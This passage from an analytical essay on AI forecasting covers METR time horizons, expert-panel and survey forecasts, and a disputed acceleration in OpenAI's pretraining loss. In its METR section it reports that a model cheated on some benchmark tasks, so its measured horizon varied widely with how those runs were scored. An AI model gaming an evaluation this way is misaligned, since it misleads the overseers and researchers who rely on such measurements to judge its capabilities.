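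Other forecasters also stayed close to the old trend line. In early 2026, traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a play-money prediction market, put the chance of a figure above 20 hours at 53% and above 40 hours at only 14%. An informal poll of METR's own staff, quoted on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026*, found average probabilities of 68% for more than 16 hours and 29% for more than 32. Those answers suggest a middle estimate between 20 and 25 hours, although only 10 to 12 people answered each question.

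METR's staff know this chart better than anyone, so seeing it displayed could hardly have given them new information. They may have given the old rate too much weight or expected the boost from reinforcement learning to fade.

The test has made it difficult to say who was right. Since 8 May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which also describes what happened in June when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on some tasks, and its time horizon depended on how METR scored those runs:

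| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The first is below Cotra's January median and the other two are far above it. A question about the highest figure METR publishes can therefore have a different answer from one about what models can do. An organiser who displays this series needs a rule for what happens if the test stops working.

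The growth rate has held up better than the individual horizon estimates. In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which METR's analysis treats as known. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error in the horizons cancels out if it affects every model equally and the forecast question resolves on METR's own series, but it matters a great deal to a forecaster who wants to know when AI will manage a real month of work. The growth rate could still be distorted if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because the longest tasks would then look shorter than they are. The data needed to check this aren't public.

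METR published new measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Forecasters who extend the main trend line are therefore projecting progress on tasks with clear success criteria.

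### The expert panel's short and long forecasts

Participants in the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered two questions about the 80% time horizon. One, described earlier, was what it would be at the end of 2026, and the median forecasts were 3 to 3.5 hours, up from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The other was when a model would reach eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

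Together, the two answers give the growth rate each group expected in each period. The table assumes that a model reaches eight hours in the middle of the stated year.

| Group | End of 2026 | Implied doubling time until then | Eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 34 months |
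| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 7 years |

The experts' first answer looks like an extension of the seven-month trend, but their second doesn't. At that rate, a model would go from 3.4 to eight hours by about September 2027, whereas the experts expected growth to become nearly five times slower as soon as 2026 ended. They damped the trend much more than people did in the laboratory, which suggests that an organiser who sees only the short forecast could wrongly conclude that the panel trusts the trend.

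Medians can exaggerate such a pattern, because the median panelist may be a different person on each question. Some panelists may also have expected METR to run out of tasks. But these two effects would have to explain a gap of almost three years between the experts' median and the old trend line.

The match with the seven-month rate doesn't prove anchoring. The institute doesn't mention a chart or growth rate in its account of the survey, so forecasters who followed the trend may have done so from memory. Following it would have been reasonable, because METR found in its original paper that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons but grew similarly. The model with the 1.5-hour figure was also already out when the survey opened. Measured from its release, the growth the panel expected was slightly slower than the table implies.

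The panelists clearly didn't extend the faster rate. Doubling every 131 days from 1.5 hours gives about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The Mythos result of 3.1 hours arrived 18 days after the survey opened. Even at the old rate, extrapolating from that result gives 6.7 hours, about twice the experts' median. The forecast may have been too short mainly because its starting point was out of date.

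### Out-of-date baselines in the 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people and asked them to make forecasts for the end of 2025. Respondents came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were probably more optimistic about AI progress than almost any other group of forecasters.

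Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks. The second column shows the best score when the survey opened, and the third shows the score after OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey.

| Benchmark | Score at opening | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
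| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was closer than a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks, though only slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified if the no-change forecast starts from the o3 score. The respondents certainly weren't stuck at the baseline values. The survey's organisers updated the displayed figures several weeks after it opened, and Epoch AI found that some of the lower SWE-bench forecasts had started from the old figure of 55%. Even so, the median SWE-bench forecast was too high, because many respondents expected the score to climb quickly towards its ceiling.

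Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. They saw a baseline of $4.7 billion and forecast $16 billion. The result was $30.4 billion. That baseline relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI later put the December total at about $6.4 billion.

The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, which splits into an error in the starting point and an error in growth:

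30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.40)

The first bracket is the ratio of the true starting value to the displayed one, 1.36. The second is the ratio of actual growth during 2025 (4.75-fold) to the growth that takes $4.7 billion to $16 billion (3.40-fold), or 1.40. Because the errors multiply, each one's share of the miss is proportional to its logarithm. The natural logarithms are 0.31 and 0.33, so the old baseline and faster growth each account for about half.

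That split assumes that respondents read $4.7 billion as the current figure. If they knew it dated from August, they had 16 months of growth to forecast, not 12. Going from 4.7 to 16 in 16 months is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, and many of the respondents who explained their answers wrote that they expected growth of two to three times a year. In that case the whole miss came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.1-fold a year from August. If the organisers had printed the date next to the number, they would have known which mistake people made, and might have kept respondents from reading the figure as current.

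A more recent baseline would still have given too low a forecast. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, more than a third below the actual result. Extending a growth rate also underestimates the result when growth speeds up.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

The newest disputed break concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Companies often express it as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's own record. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

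In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss more than five years at the old rate would.

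Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the new trend as roughly four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits it. A range that wide is expected with 13 points in total and less than a year of data after the bend.

People who think the break will last argue that AI now does part of the research that produces better AI, so faster progress would lead to further acceleration. The best evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up was probably due to AI doing research, and METR saw no bottleneck that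 would stop further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

The simplest argument against a lasting break in OpenAI's loss is that the company was catching up. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. Fixing the problem would have let the company apply all that research together and then use computing power it previously couldn't. Loss would then fall steeply for a while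 before returning to a slower decline.

METR's fitted lines give a rough idea of what "slower" might mean. From late 2022 to November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.07 before the bend and 0.12 after it, an average of nearly 0.05 a year. If OpenAI had only been catching up, that average would be a better guide to 2027 than either line. The expected fall that year would then be about 0.05, compared with 0.16 if the new rate lasts or 0.02 if the old one returns.

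Anthropic's figures fit the catching-up explanation fairly well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's account of METR's analysis. METR says part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic would therefore have had less to catch up on. The two companies used different test data, though, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

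A break in the loss trend also doesn't necessarily mean a break in capabilities. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index changed course at the same time. In a note on 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss much. Similarly, Kaplan says large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved the capabilities of Anthropic's models but barely changed their loss. In an OpenAI example from Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster shown only a loss chart would have missed that improvement, and one shown only the 2026 drop might expect a jump in capability that hasn't appeared.

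Even where capability did speed up, it may have done so only once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability scores each had a single speedup of about twofold, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Both speedups could come from the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. The industry's leading score seemed to accelerate in 2024 because OpenAI took the lead, and Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. On this reading, a forecaster who multiplied the two speedups would expect growth at four times the original rate, when each company's score is rising at about twice its own earlier rate.

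A chart of the industry's best model hides that distinction because it connects points from different companies. If one company's progress explains a bend, a chart with a separate line for each company will show it. Catching up is the better explanation of OpenAI's sudden drop in loss, since it fits the timing and the lack of a matching capability jump. That explanation has little bearing on whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The next few models from both companies will be much better evidence than another fit to the current 13.

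### Trend lines against intuition

Some AI forecasters think that extending the trend line gives more accurate forecasts than human judgement about whether progress will slow. Obstacles, such as a shortage of data or a test that looks too hard, are much easier to think of than the discoveries that will get round them. Past growth already includes the effect of such discoveries, even though nobody predicted them individually.

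The 2022 tournament is the most commonly cited evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average probability each group gave to what eventually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
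| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes aren't independent tests, because general improvement in language models drove all of them. Experts' errors were smaller, since they gave the outcomes about two and a half times as much probability on average as the other group did. But both groups underestimated progress on every question.

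This doesn't quite show that extending a trend line would have done better. The institute compared forecasters with simple extrapolation across all the resolved questions together and gave no separate result for AI. The olympiad question had no trend to extend, because the record of AI gold medals is all zeros until the year an AI first wins one. A chart of that record would have encouraged the wrong answer. A chart of scores on related mathematics tests might have helped.

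The 2025 survey offers cleaner comparisons. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, and Epoch AI thinks this was partly because respondents discussed how hard the test was instead of extending its past scores. They also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. In another question, respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.4% at the time, they forecast 2%, and the result was 0.625%. Repeating the old figure would have been off by about 0.2 points, while the forecasters were off by 1.4.

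The weakness of the argument is that the data rarely give a single trend. In METR's series, extrapolating from the same five-hour starting point gives 18 hours or 110, depending on the window of past data used, and a forecaster has to judge which window to choose. METR prefers an exponential curve partly because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth had not yet slowed and because small differences in early data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. These are good reasons to describe the past with an exponential, but a forecaster can't use them to predict when the curve will bend.

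Forecasters also need to know what a future point on the trend line would mean. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate its own development, explains why the group began looking beyond time horizons. Nobody knows what time horizon would let a company replace its software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether to expect the trend to steepen as computing power and algorithms improve. The group now also considers revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

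Most benchmarks also have a maximum score, which a straight trend line will eventually cross. The average RE-Bench score can't exceed about 1.82, given the most a program can achieve on each of its seven tasks, yet some respondents forecast higher. Marking that limit on the chart would have ruled out those answers, but it might have drawn other forecasts towards the limit.

Forecasters can extrapolate a benchmark score correctly and still misjudge how useful AI will be. According to METR's *Notes*, researchers found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the fixes by recent AI agents that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. In 2025, forecasters mostly predicted benchmark scores correctly but underestimated companies' revenue, which was almost twice their forecast.
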